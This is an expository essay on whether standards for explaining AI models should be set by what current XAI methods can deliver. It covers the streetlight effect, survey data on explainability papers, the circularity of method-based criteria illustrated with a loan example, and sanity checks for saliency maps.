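# Should standards for explaining AI models be set by what current methods can deliver?

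## What a standard for explanations of AI models is

Banks, hospitals and courts rely on models whose workings nobody can fully follow. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that produces accounts of why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general. Engineers want these accounts so they can find faults, and people affected by a model's predictions want them so they can understand or contest a decision. A standard is a criterion that such an account must meet to count as an explanation, to be a good one, or to satisfy a requirement.

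Researchers have not settled on a standard for explanations of AI models. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg observe in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that the field does not agree on what an explanation is or when a model is interpretable. Current methods also tend to deliver less than people ordinarily mean by an explanation. Anyone who sets a standard must therefore either keep that ordinary meaning as the criterion and report that the methods fail it, or change the criterion until some method passes.

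### Why a readable network is hard to explain

Much of the difficulty comes from neural networks, which consist of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close enough to the known answers.

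Anyone with access to the model can read every weight. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could print all the weights together with the activations, the numbers that the units produce for a given input. The printout would in a sense come straight from the decision process, but for all but trivial problems, nobody could understand or use it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, attribute the difficulty to the interactions between units, which are so complex that scientists who know all the parameters still cannot easily match the network's activity to features that people recognise in the data. For example, a credit model need not have a single weight that represents "late payment".

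Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that an explanation has to rest on facts and be something people can grasp. Suppose someone explains a model's output by citing the entire model, its training data, its training process and the origin of each. Nothing relevant is missing, but Räz denies that this is an explanation, because no person could take it in. The two requirements are hard to meet together, since an account small enough to grasp usually omits or distorts some of the facts.

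When people call a model a black box, they may mean that it is too complex to understand or that it is secret, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A company may keep a three-line formula secret, and the remedy then is to disclose it. Standards for explanation matter when disclosing a model would not help people understand it.

### The thing explained and the thing that explains it

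Philosophers of science call what is being explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Räz proposes sorting explanations of models by both. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a model's score. The explanandum is one output if the applicant asks why she got that result, and the whole model if a supervisor asks how it treats applicants in general. In either case, the explanans might be the data about the applicant, the overall pattern of inputs and outputs, the internal computations, or the training procedure.

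According to Räz, the best answer to an applicant who wants her own result explained may still draw on the model's internals or its training. Sheh and Monteath use the example of an autonomous military machine that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap can show which pixels mattered, but the people in charge would also want to know how training led to the mistake, because that may suggest where else the machine will make it. If a standard specifies neither what must be explained nor what information the explanation must use, a developer can meet it by answering a different question from the one people asked.

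### The families of methods

An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow its decision logic directly. Rudin describes a model with three rules that predicts re-arrest using only age and the number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool in the US justice system that takes in more than 130 factors. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model actually computes.

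The other families use a separate procedure to explain a model after it has been trained. These explanations are called post-hoc.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either across all inputs or only near one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a local version, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original input.

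Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. In SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), a feature's score is how much learning its value changes the expected prediction, averaged over every possible order of learning the features. The scores and a baseline add up to the model's output. The families overlap, since Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's linear model is also a set of feature scores of the same form.

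A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with £45,000. Such an explanation relates the decision to facts about the applicant without describing how the model works internally.

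In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active components. Researchers then try to label these components, for instance by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. They also alter or switch off parts of the model and record what happens to the output.

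### What a standard can govern

Some standards specify what counts as an explanation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision, which is what a heatmap displays. They use this definition to set the vocabulary for a tutorial, and they say they want to characterise a model's behaviour without going into its inner workings. Räz instead starts from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question.

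Whether neural networks count as explainable can depend on how "explanation" is defined. Sheh and Monteath attribute much of the disagreement to the different kinds of explanation the parties expect. They find Montavon and colleagues' definition unnecessarily narrow, and note that researchers can make neural networks explainable under it. Philosophers also disagree, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that established theories of explanation already cover the outputs of deep networks. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) write in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that machine learning has "re-purposed" the word, which has a fairly well-defined meaning in law, philosophy and the social sciences. They argue that most of what XAI produces resembles a scientific model, a rough approximation that is useful to experts who know where it fails and potentially misleading to everyone else.

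What makes an explanation good is a separate question from what counts as one. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be intelligible to its intended audience and faithful to the model's behaviour near the input. Bordt and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation is mathematically a statistic, because it reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a dataset to one. Any output of LIME or SHAP fits that description, so somebody has to establish separately that the numbers are faithful or useful. Bordt and colleagues doubt that many attribution methods would pass such a test, because different methods give very different answers about which features were important.

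A standard can also be what an authority may require of a developer, or of a company that uses the model. Legislators can write such a requirement into law, as the European Union has in its data protection rules, and a customer can write one into a contract.

Using the word "explanation" more loosely does not weaken the demand that explanations be faithful to the model. Suppose the bank that refused the loan fits a surrogate to its model and sends the applicant a list of grounds that includes her income, time in her current job and postcode. We can call this list an explanation and still think it a bad one, because the surrogate may have picked out postcode only because it correlates with income, even though the model never reads it. Rudin describes the same fault in criminal justice, where a surrogate could give race as the ground for a prediction although the model used only age and criminal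 history, both of which correlate with race.

Or suppose the law requires only that a bank name one change that would have reversed its refusal. A researcher can accept that law and still deny that "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" explains how the model reached its result. We can also relax the test of a good explanation and keep the duty strict. An engineer looking for faults might be content with a surrogate that agrees with the model nine times in ten, while the regulator forbids the bank to send the surrogate's output to applicants because it would be wrong for one in ten of them.

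The separation fails when a rule uses the word "explanation" without defining it. If a statute requires only that the bank give the applicant "an explanation", whoever decides what counts as an explanation also decides what the bank must provide. A definition written for a software paper could then determine what the law requires.

### Where a standard comes from and how strict it is

People often confuse the source of a standard with its strictness. A standard is method-based if it is justified by what existing explanation methods can deliver, and independent if its justification makes no reference to that. An independent standard may appeal instead to a theory of explanation or to the use somebody has for the explanation. The definitions allow either kind to be low or high, though it is natural to picture method-based standards as low and independent ones as high. Here are four possible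 rules for the bank's letter of refusal.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Method-based | Any list of influential inputs will do, because attribution software can produce one for every model. | The letter must name a change that reverses the refusal when the bank re-runs the model, because search software can find and check one. |
| Independent | One true ground will do, because that is enough for the applicant to spot an error in her file. | The letter must give the complete and true grounds, because nothing less is an explanation, whether or not any method can recover them. |

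One way to tell whether a standard is based on current methods is to consider what would happen if those methods improved. A standard based on them should change too, while an independent one would stay the same and more models might pass it.

Actual proposals often combine what people need from an explanation with what is feasible. Rudin sets a demanding standard, interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, but part of her case concerns feasibility. She reports that on structured data with meaningful features, such models often predict about as well as black boxes. Wachter and colleagues ask for less, since their explanations don't require opening the black box, but they argue from the applicant's need to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Feasibility still plays some part in their argument, because they count the technical difficulty of explaining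 complex algorithms among the obstacles that counterfactuals avoid.

Permanent limits on explanation also need to be distinguished from the limits of current methods. Ribeiro and colleagues settle for faithfulness near one input, and they note that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. No future method will change that, so allowing for it does not make a standard method-based. They also remark that finding simple explanations faithful to a complex model everywhere "remains a challenge". That was a limit of the methods available in 2016, and a standard that allowed for it would need to be justified again each time the methods improved.

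Five positions on the choice between criteria and methods are open:

- Keep independent criteria and admit failure where the methods miss them; anyone who insists that explanations be true must, in Beisbart and Räz's phrase, "bite the bullet and wait" until someone knows how these networks work.
- Fit the criteria to the methods, as a field does when it adopts a definition like that of Lundberg and Lee, for whom an explanation model is "any interpretable approximation of the original model".
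- Take the criteria from the purpose, so that what the applicant, the engineer or the judge has to do with an account decides what it must contain, as Wachter and colleagues propose.
- Revise criteria and methods together, judging today's methods by today's criteria while allowing what the methods uncover to correct the criteria.
- Give up the word "explanation" for approximations of black boxes and call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends", as Rudin suggests, or go further with the philosopher Krishnan, who would pursue the goals behind interpretability directly and leave the notion out of it.

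## The streetlight effect in explainability research

A standard based on available methods depends on which methods researchers chose to build. If they mostly built the easy ones, the standard will require what those methods can deliver. Critics of explainable AI say something like this has happened, and they often use a joke to make the point.

### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a story about a drunk man who dropped his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

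The joke is at least a century old. In *Joke*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man searches Copley Square for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into methodology in 1964, under the name "the principle of the drunkard's search". He was writing about the behavioural sciences, but he first criticised other philosophers, who had worked out tidy logical reconstructions of scientific reasoning. Kaplan thought the merits of a reconstruction mattered less than whether it clarified how scientists actually reason. He believed the same fault spoiled much of behavioural science. He later listed it beside another failing, the "law of the instrument", which says that a small boy with a hammer finds that everything he meets needs pounding.

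### When it pays to search under the lamp

The man in the joke knows that his keys are in the park, so his search under the streetlight is bound to fail. Researchers rarely know where the answer is, so it can make sense for them to look where searching is easiest.

Suppose the keys have a 0.1 chance of being under the lamp and a 0.9 chance of being somewhere in the dark. If a searcher under the lamp has a 0.9 chance of finding keys that are there, that search succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a searcher in the dark has only a 0.2 chance of finding keys that are there, that search succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, twice as high. In this example, searching under the lamp is the better choice only if the chance of finding keys that are in the dark falls below 0.1.

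If we hold the two chances of finding the keys fixed and vary the odds on where they are, the lamp is the better choice once the chance that the keys are under it exceeds about 18%. So a person can think the answer is quite unlikely to be in the easy place and still be right to start there.

Search time also matters. If searching in the dark takes three times as long, it yields 0.06 per hour, compared with 0.09 under the lamp, so someone with only one hour should stay under the lamp. Researchers who defend choosing a tractable problem usually make this kind of argument.

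However, the argument gets weaker each time the search fails. If the chance of finding keys that are in the dark is only 0.05, the lamp is the better place to start, because the first search there succeeds with probability 0.09, compared with 0.045 in the dark. If that search fails, the chance that the keys are under the lamp drops from 0.1 to about 0.011, since the searcher would probably have seen them. A second search there would succeed about one time in a hundred, compared with about one time in twenty for a search in the dark. A searcher who sensibly starts under the lamp may therefore do much better to move to the dark after one failure, provided they can tell that the search has failed.

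### How good data can narrow a search

This calculation is for one person searching alone. In a research field, many people search at once, and each can read what the others have found. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses an economic model to show that perfectly rational people can explore too little in this setting.

In the model, each agent picks a project in each of two periods. A project has a low, medium or high value, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. After the first period, everyone sees the values of the chosen projects, and in the second period anyone may switch to the best of them. Agents who choose the same project each receive its full value, much as any number of laboratories can use the same published method.

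Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project pays the medium amount. Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which this knowledge does harm. There are five agents and five projects, and a project pays 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. An agent who takes the known project twice earns 12. An agent who tries an unknown project first can expect only 3.6 from it. In the second period she stays with the unknown project if it turned out to pay 15, which happens one time in five, and otherwise returns to the known one, so she can expect 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, so she and every other agent are better off staying with the known project.

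The other four agents could have used anything she discovered, so each would have gained 1.8 on average if she had tried something new. She would have lost 0.6, but the rest of the group would have gained 7.2 in total. With no information at the start, the five agents have no reason to choose the same project. They try all five, find a high-paying one in 67% of cases, and earn about 14.6 each. When they know about the medium project, they earn 12 each and never find a high-paying one.

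Whether settling for a moderately good option is a mistake depends on how likely it is that a much better one exists. If we cut the chance of a high payoff to 5% and raise the chance of a low one to 85%, members of the uninformed group earn only about 6.7 each, and everyone should be glad of the medium project.

The team then tested the model on people. In December 2024 they recruited 180 participants, most of them students, for an online game run from Vienna. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (with 60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version of the payoffs, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Players chose in turn and could see which mountains the others had picked, but the gems were revealed only at the end of the first period. Players then chose again, and their earnings from the two periods were added together. In 240 of the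 720 rounds, players received no information beforehand. In the rest, the experimenters first showed them one mountain that held a topaz (120 rounds), a ruby (240) or a diamond (120).

Showing a group of players a ruby lowered their earnings by about 5% compared with showing them nothing. It also cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points and, in rounds that had a diamond, made them 56% less likely to find one. Showing them a topaz had no significant effect, and showing them a diamond helped a great deal.

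Competition weakened the pattern. When any gem chosen by more than three players became worthless, the ruby no longer reduced earnings, though it still discouraged exploration. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the initial information made no significant difference.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early candidates had looked poor. One of their examples is Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, which drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists did not identify the responsible gene until 1999.

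None of this evidence comes from AI research, so it applies there only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in some respects. A feature attribution tool such as SHAP resembles the ruby because it is public and free, and one laboratory's use of it doesn't make it less useful to another. Someone might spend two years working out what a good explanation would have to contain, and everyone else could then use the result without having done any of the work. The analogy is weaker on value, because the players knew exactly what a ruby was worth, while the worth of any explanation method is disputed. The model does show that a field can cluster around what is easy to study even if nobody in it is lazy or confused, so the streetlight charge doesn't require that explainability researchers be either.

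### Easy questions, easy measures and redefined goals

People use the phrase "streetlight effect" for several different habits. Only one of them changes the standard.

The most familiar form of the streetlight effect is choosing an easy question. *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, an ethnographer's article in The New Republic, defines the effect as researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study. A researcher who wants to explain credit decisions, for example, might work on animal photographs instead because there are large public collections of them. She may be neglecting the problem that matters, but she hasn't changed what would count as explaining a credit decision.

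A researcher can also keep the hard question but choose an easy measure. Suppose she studies credit decisions and wants explanations that help applicants spot errors in their files. Testing that would require recruiting applicants, so she instead measures how often a surrogate model agrees with the original, which software can compute overnight. This measure may be a poor guide to whether applicants can spot errors. But her goal hasn't changed, and anyone can check the measure against it by running the study with applicants.

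Redefining the goal is different in kind. A researcher finds that her software produces a list of influential inputs, then announces that "explanation" means such a list. This is as if the man under the streetlight found a bottle opener and decided it was his keys. Nobody can then show that she failed, because she has removed the criterion they would have used.

Failing to find the keys under the streetlight is normally evidence that they are elsewhere, and it should prompt people to search in the dark. Researchers who choose easy questions or easy measures may waste years, but they can still learn from their failures. If they lower the criterion for success each time a search fails, they never recognize the failure and have no reason to look elsewhere.

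A scientist can be justified in changing her goal, for example if she discovers that the original goal made no sense or that what she found is worth more than what she was looking for. But she needs a reason beyond the fact that she found something else.

### What explainability papers contain

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic case that explainability research has the wrong priorities. They argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before it had clear objectives or ways to evaluate them. They do not call for work on methods to stop, and they accept that practitioners may find the tools useful. Rudin, whose case for interpretable models came up earlier, is one of the ten authors.

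To see what the field produces, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected papers from recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched the abstracts for keywords, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each match was mainly about explaining machine learning models. This left 617 papers. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions covered only what the papers claim to do, because the researchers did not trust a language model to judge scientific merit. They later ran the same questions on smaller sets of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing.

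| Share of papers that claim to | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

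About a fifth of the papers from the three main conferences emphasized theory, but the theory mostly dealt with matters peripheral to explainability. Nearly half the papers showed applications in computer vision, about a quarter in language, and fewer than 1% in speech or audio.

These figures most strongly support the charge that researchers favor easy measures. Papers were about five times as likely to test faithfulness, which usually needs only a computer, as to test explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. They cite an earlier review of evaluations in explainable AI, which found that one in three papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone. They also warn of a "phantom" category of metrics that are mathematically precise but don't show whether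 an explanation helps with a task.

The figures are weaker evidence of redefined goals. A paper without a formal definition may not have changed its goal, but may simply never have stated one clearly enough for a reader to tell. That is still a problem, because a reader who doesn't know what the researchers set out to find cannot judge whether they found it or settled for something else.

These numbers are uncertain because the team checked few of the language model's answers. The model gave more than 12,000 answers. The team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate near 12% matters little for the finding that 77% of papers propose methods, but it matters much more for the finding that 11% include user studies, because the error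 is about as large as the figure itself. If the mistakes all ran in one direction, the true share of papers with user studies could be close to zero or above a fifth.

The wording of the questions also matters. The model had to say whether a paper claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition. A paper that states a precise objective in ordinary words would get a "no", even though Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. A paper that defines an objective carefully and then builds a method to meet it would probably count as a methods paper. There is also no comparison with other branches of machine learning, where new methods are a common contribution too, so the 77% may reflect machine learning conferences more than explainability.

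The sample also includes much work that the criticism is not aimed at. In the detailed results, the model classed about half of the papers as mainly concerned with models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. About 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are mainly criticising methods that are presented as useful to somebody, not research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding. A user study would be irrelevant to some of that research.

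Finally, the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The 11% therefore describes papers that machine learning researchers write for one another. The share of explanation methods that have been tested with users could be higher, since someone else may have tested a method later and published the study elsewhere.

### What practitioners choose

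The same team surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. When asked why they had picked a particular method, with several answers allowed, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and only 29.4% said it had rigorous research behind it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues read this as a sign that availability and habit guide the choice of method more than evidence does. Other answers support this reading. Feature attribution was by far the most common approach, yet its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. In answer to another question, 23.5% said they had not evaluated at all whether their explanations were correct. Some of these respondents assumed they were, because the explanations matched what they expected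 to see.

That last answer describes another way of relaxing a standard. A person who accepts an explanation because it agrees with her expectations is no longer checking whether it matches the model. An explanation is most valuable to somebody looking for faults when the model is doing something she did not expect, and in that case she would reject the true explanation and accept a false one.

The sample is too small for fine comparisons. Eighteen people mentioned ease and 10 mentioned rigour, and some may have mentioned both. Of the 34 participants, 70.6% worked in universities and 17.6% in industry, so we can learn little from their answers about banks or hospitals. People who found explanations useful may also have been more likely to take part, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out. It can also be reasonable to prefer a well-documented tool, since a rigorous method doesn't help someone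 who misuses it because she couldn't understand the manual.

Most respondents were happy with the results, with 44.1% saying that the method had helped significantly and another 32.4% moderately. This counts against the idea that current methods are useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations even while misunderstanding and misusing them. Since so many respondents did not know how to check an explanation, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were good.

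For comparison, another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Six cited rigorous backing as a reason for their choice, and seven said the method had helped significantly. The sample is too small to settle anything, but these respondents had no separate explanation that needed checking against the model.

### Whether methods can come before theory

Defenders of current practice can point to the history of deep learning. Engineers found architectures and training algorithms that worked long before anyone could say why, and the theory is still incomplete. If researchers had insisted on theoretical foundations first, they might have made no progress. On this view, explainability researchers should keep building methods, and agreement about what an explanation is will emerge from the methods that prove useful.

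Moshkovitz and colleagues reject this argument. In deep learning, they say, the methods had a measurable use. Predictions improved, researchers converged on benchmarks, and it was clear which ideas were working. They see no comparable signal in explainability research, and without one they expect further methods to add to the confusion.

I think this reply is stronger than it may look, because the example supports it. People building image classifiers did not know how their networks worked, but they knew that success meant correctly labelling pictures the network had not seen. That standard was independent of their technique, since a rival technique could have met it just as well. It was in place before the methods that eventually met it, and it did not get easier when methods failed. Deep learning shows that researchers can do without a theory of why their methods work, but not that they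 can do without a criterion for whether those methods work.

The disagreement then depends on whether explainability research has such a criterion. Concrete benefits from explanation, such as finding a fault or improving a model's performance, are candidates, and about 76% of the papers in the survey claimed to show one. These benefits are measurable in principle, since a team either finds a planted fault or doesn't. But researchers can choose a different benefit and measure for each paper, so the results do not provide a record of one method overtaking another. Moshkovitz and colleagues list the design of common benchmarks among the field's open problems, and they ask what the field's equivalent would be of ImageNet, the image collection on which researchers compared classifiers for years.

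They also consider an objection from the opposite direction. If many existing methods are broken or misleading, building foundations under them may waste effort, and researchers would do better to drop them and try new ones. They answer that by foundations they mean goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet, not theorems about today's methods. The distinction matters because even rigorous theorems about LIME or SHAP could leave the field still setting its standards by what current methods can deliver.

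A more practical worry is that companies deploy new models every few months, so a rough tool today may prevent more harm than a sound framework in ten years. Moshkovitz and colleagues grant that quick methods can bring quick insights, but argue that careful foundations would achieve more in the long run. They don't estimate how long the foundations would take. That matters because, by the earlier calculation, searching in the dark is no longer the better choice if it takes long enough.

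### The same charge against alignment research

Wentworth (2024) makes this criticism of a neighbouring field in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems much more capable than people. Wentworth claims that most alignment researchers have turned to easy problems instead of problems on which humanity's survival may depend.

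Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, which Wentworth considers a central problem. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob picks something easier and soon has small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. As this happens many times, the field fills with people like Bob, although nobody decided that his problem was the important one. Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation. A researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem and sees no way to begin will often flinch, return to something easier, and justify the choice afterwards.

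The selection story would work just as well in explainability research. A doctoral student who spends a year asking what an explanation is may have nothing to publish, while one who adjusts an attribution method has a paper. But an account of how a field could come to neglect hard problems is not evidence that one has. Wentworth says he takes the neglect as given and is not trying to convince those who doubt it. He also concedes that under his selection model the easy problems might be the right ones to work on.

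One later reviewer of Wentworth's post held that much of what he calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems, though the reviewer agreed that streetlighting does sometimes occur. Another found the post's account of flinching insightful but doubted that research must always aim at a given big problem, and thought that people with good judgement can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

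Leo Gao, a researcher who has worked on sparse autoencoders, replied by citing the history of language models. Sceptics long insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so made no progress towards real intelligence. Gao thinks this view was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. He argued that progress on a hard problem does not always look like work on its core. He added that most work in any field is poor, so pointing to poor work does not show that there is no good work.

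Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work also wins attention and imitators. He proposed judging research by whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem, with all the changes that would bring. Gao replied that attention had been a bad guide in language modelling too, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and the first major paper on how performance grows with scale went almost unnoticed. He suggested that interpretability might pass Wentworth's test. He thought it was roughly where language models were at the time of GPT-2, and that it could turn out to be what works or a dead end.

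The two largely agreed on this point. Wentworth said he had not had interpretability in mind. He considered about 90% of it poor, usually because of the streetlight effect, but the pressures that determine which work succeeds in the field did not seem too bad to him. If humanity had about ten times as much time as he expects, he would call the field plausibly on track to handle the core problems. He was harsher about four other lines of research that Gao put forward, which he dismissed as basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people.

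Both sets of critics think their fields search in the wrong place, but they make some allowance for research on the internals of models. Moshkovitz and colleagues do so because the research aims at scientific understanding, and Wentworth because he thinks good work can still win out there. Neither reason shows that what the fields are looking for is inside the network. When researchers claim a practical use for what they find there, that claim can be tested like any other. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which explanations from sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour.

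## Criteria taken from the methods they judge

The circularity objection to method-based standards is that a method will always pass a criterion taken from its own output, so passing is no evidence that the method is any good. For example, a researcher who redefines "explanation" as whatever her software produces can no longer fail to produce explanations.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues raise this objection against LIME in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). They point out that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features it would be correct for LIME to highlight, so importance came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted. This objection is too broad, because Ribeiro and colleagues do require LIME's small linear model to agree with the complex model near the input, and LIME can fail that requirement. But they provide no way to discover that LIME has picked the wrong features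 when the two models agree well.

### A loan model with a known rule

An invented example shows how this can happen. A lender approves an application if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, or if savings are at least 50, all in thousands. It refuses an applicant with an income of 35, debt of 12 and savings of 20. Since we know the whole rule, we can compare it with what each method produces.

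The first example is a local surrogate, fitted to cases where we vary the applicant's income by up to 2, her debt by up to 1 and her savings by up to 5. Nobody in that range qualifies, so a surrogate that always refuses agrees with the lender in 100% of cases. A linear surrogate fitted there would give every feature a weight of zero, so it would have perfect local fidelity without explaining anything about the refusal.

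SHAP uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to divide a team's winnings among its members. As a baseline, we choose an applicant with an income of 45, debt of 5 and savings of 60, whom the lender approves. We replace the baseline applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and note which replacement turns the approval into a refusal. Because the order matters, we repeat this for all six possible orders.

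| Order of replacement | Decision after each step | Feature charged with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, savings | Approve, approve, refuse | Savings |
| Income, savings, debt | Approve, refuse, refuse | Savings |
| Debt, income, savings | Approve, approve, refuse | Savings |
| Debt, savings, income | Approve, refuse, refuse | Savings |
| Savings, income, debt | Approve, refuse, refuse | Income |
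| Savings, debt, income | Approve, refuse, refuse | Debt |

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the feature responsible gets −1 in each row. The averages over the six rows are −2/3 for savings and −1/6 each for income and debt. They add up to −1, the drop from approval to refusal.

The arithmetic is right, but the applicant could easily misread the negative score for income as a sign that earning more would help. Her debt is too high, so the lender would still refuse her if she raised only her income, whether to 42 or to 400.

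The scores also depend on the baseline. If the approved applicant had savings of 20 instead of 60, income and debt would get −1/2 each and savings would get zero. Both sets of scores add up to −1, so the lender cannot use that property to choose which set to send.

A counterfactual explanation would be "with savings of 50, you would have got the loan". The lender can confirm that this is true by re-running the rule. But it leaves out the second route, an income of 40 with debt of 10, which the applicant may find easier. Whether a search program finds that route depends on how its designer measures distance, since the savings route changes one feature by 30 and the other changes two features by 7 in total.

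| Output | Agrees with the lender near the applicant | Scores add up to the drop from the baseline | Names a change that reverses the refusal | Gives every route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always refuse" (all weights zero) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Shapley values | No prediction to test | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Savings of 50" | No prediction to test | No scores to test | Pass | Fail |
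| The lender's rule itself | Pass | No scores to test | Pass | Pass |

Each of the three methods meets the criterion its designers had in mind, but none meets the last one, which comes from what the applicant might want to know rather than from any method. The lender's rule shows that this criterion can be met, but that rule fits in a sentence, unlike a neural network's computations.

### When the measure resembles the method

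A criterion can also favour a method without being identical to its output. Researchers often grade image heatmaps with a deletion test, in which they remove the pixels marked as most important and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. In the insertion test, they add those pixels back and record how quickly the confidence rises.

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) built a heatmap method, SHAPE, from nearly the same operation. They covered parts of an image with 6,000 random masks and scored each pixel by how much the model's confidence changed when a mask hid it. They then ran both tests on SHAPE and three established methods, using three image classifiers. SHAPE came first in three of the six comparisons and second in the rest, behind RISE, which also works by masking. On one classifier, SHAPE's deletion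 score was 0.088, where lower is better, compared with 0.174 for GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method. Yet most of SHAPE's maps were blotches that people could not interpret.

The results from Chowdhury and colleagues show that a map can score well on these tests and still be useless to the person reading it. They also suggest that methods based on masking have an advantage when the test involves removing pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests cannot be trusted without human assessment, but their results don't quite show this, because an unreadable map may be accurate if the model relies on scattered pixels.

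Researchers can exploit such advantages. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote a complaint that researchers optimise their explanations for a property they have defined, then compare other techniques by it. Benchmarks used this way become "advertisement space". *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly objects to benchmarks on "seemingly relevant criteria" that take the place of a clear motivation.

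### Randomization checks

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers should state hypotheses clearly enough for evidence to refute them. One way is to name a situation in which an explanation should change, then check whether it does.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are heatmaps of images, reflect what a network has learned. A network's weights store what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should substantially change any map that reflects that learning. The researchers randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only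 guess on new images, so its maps should also have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

GradCAM passed both tests, and so did plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. A person could easily mistake those outlines for evidence of what the network had learned.

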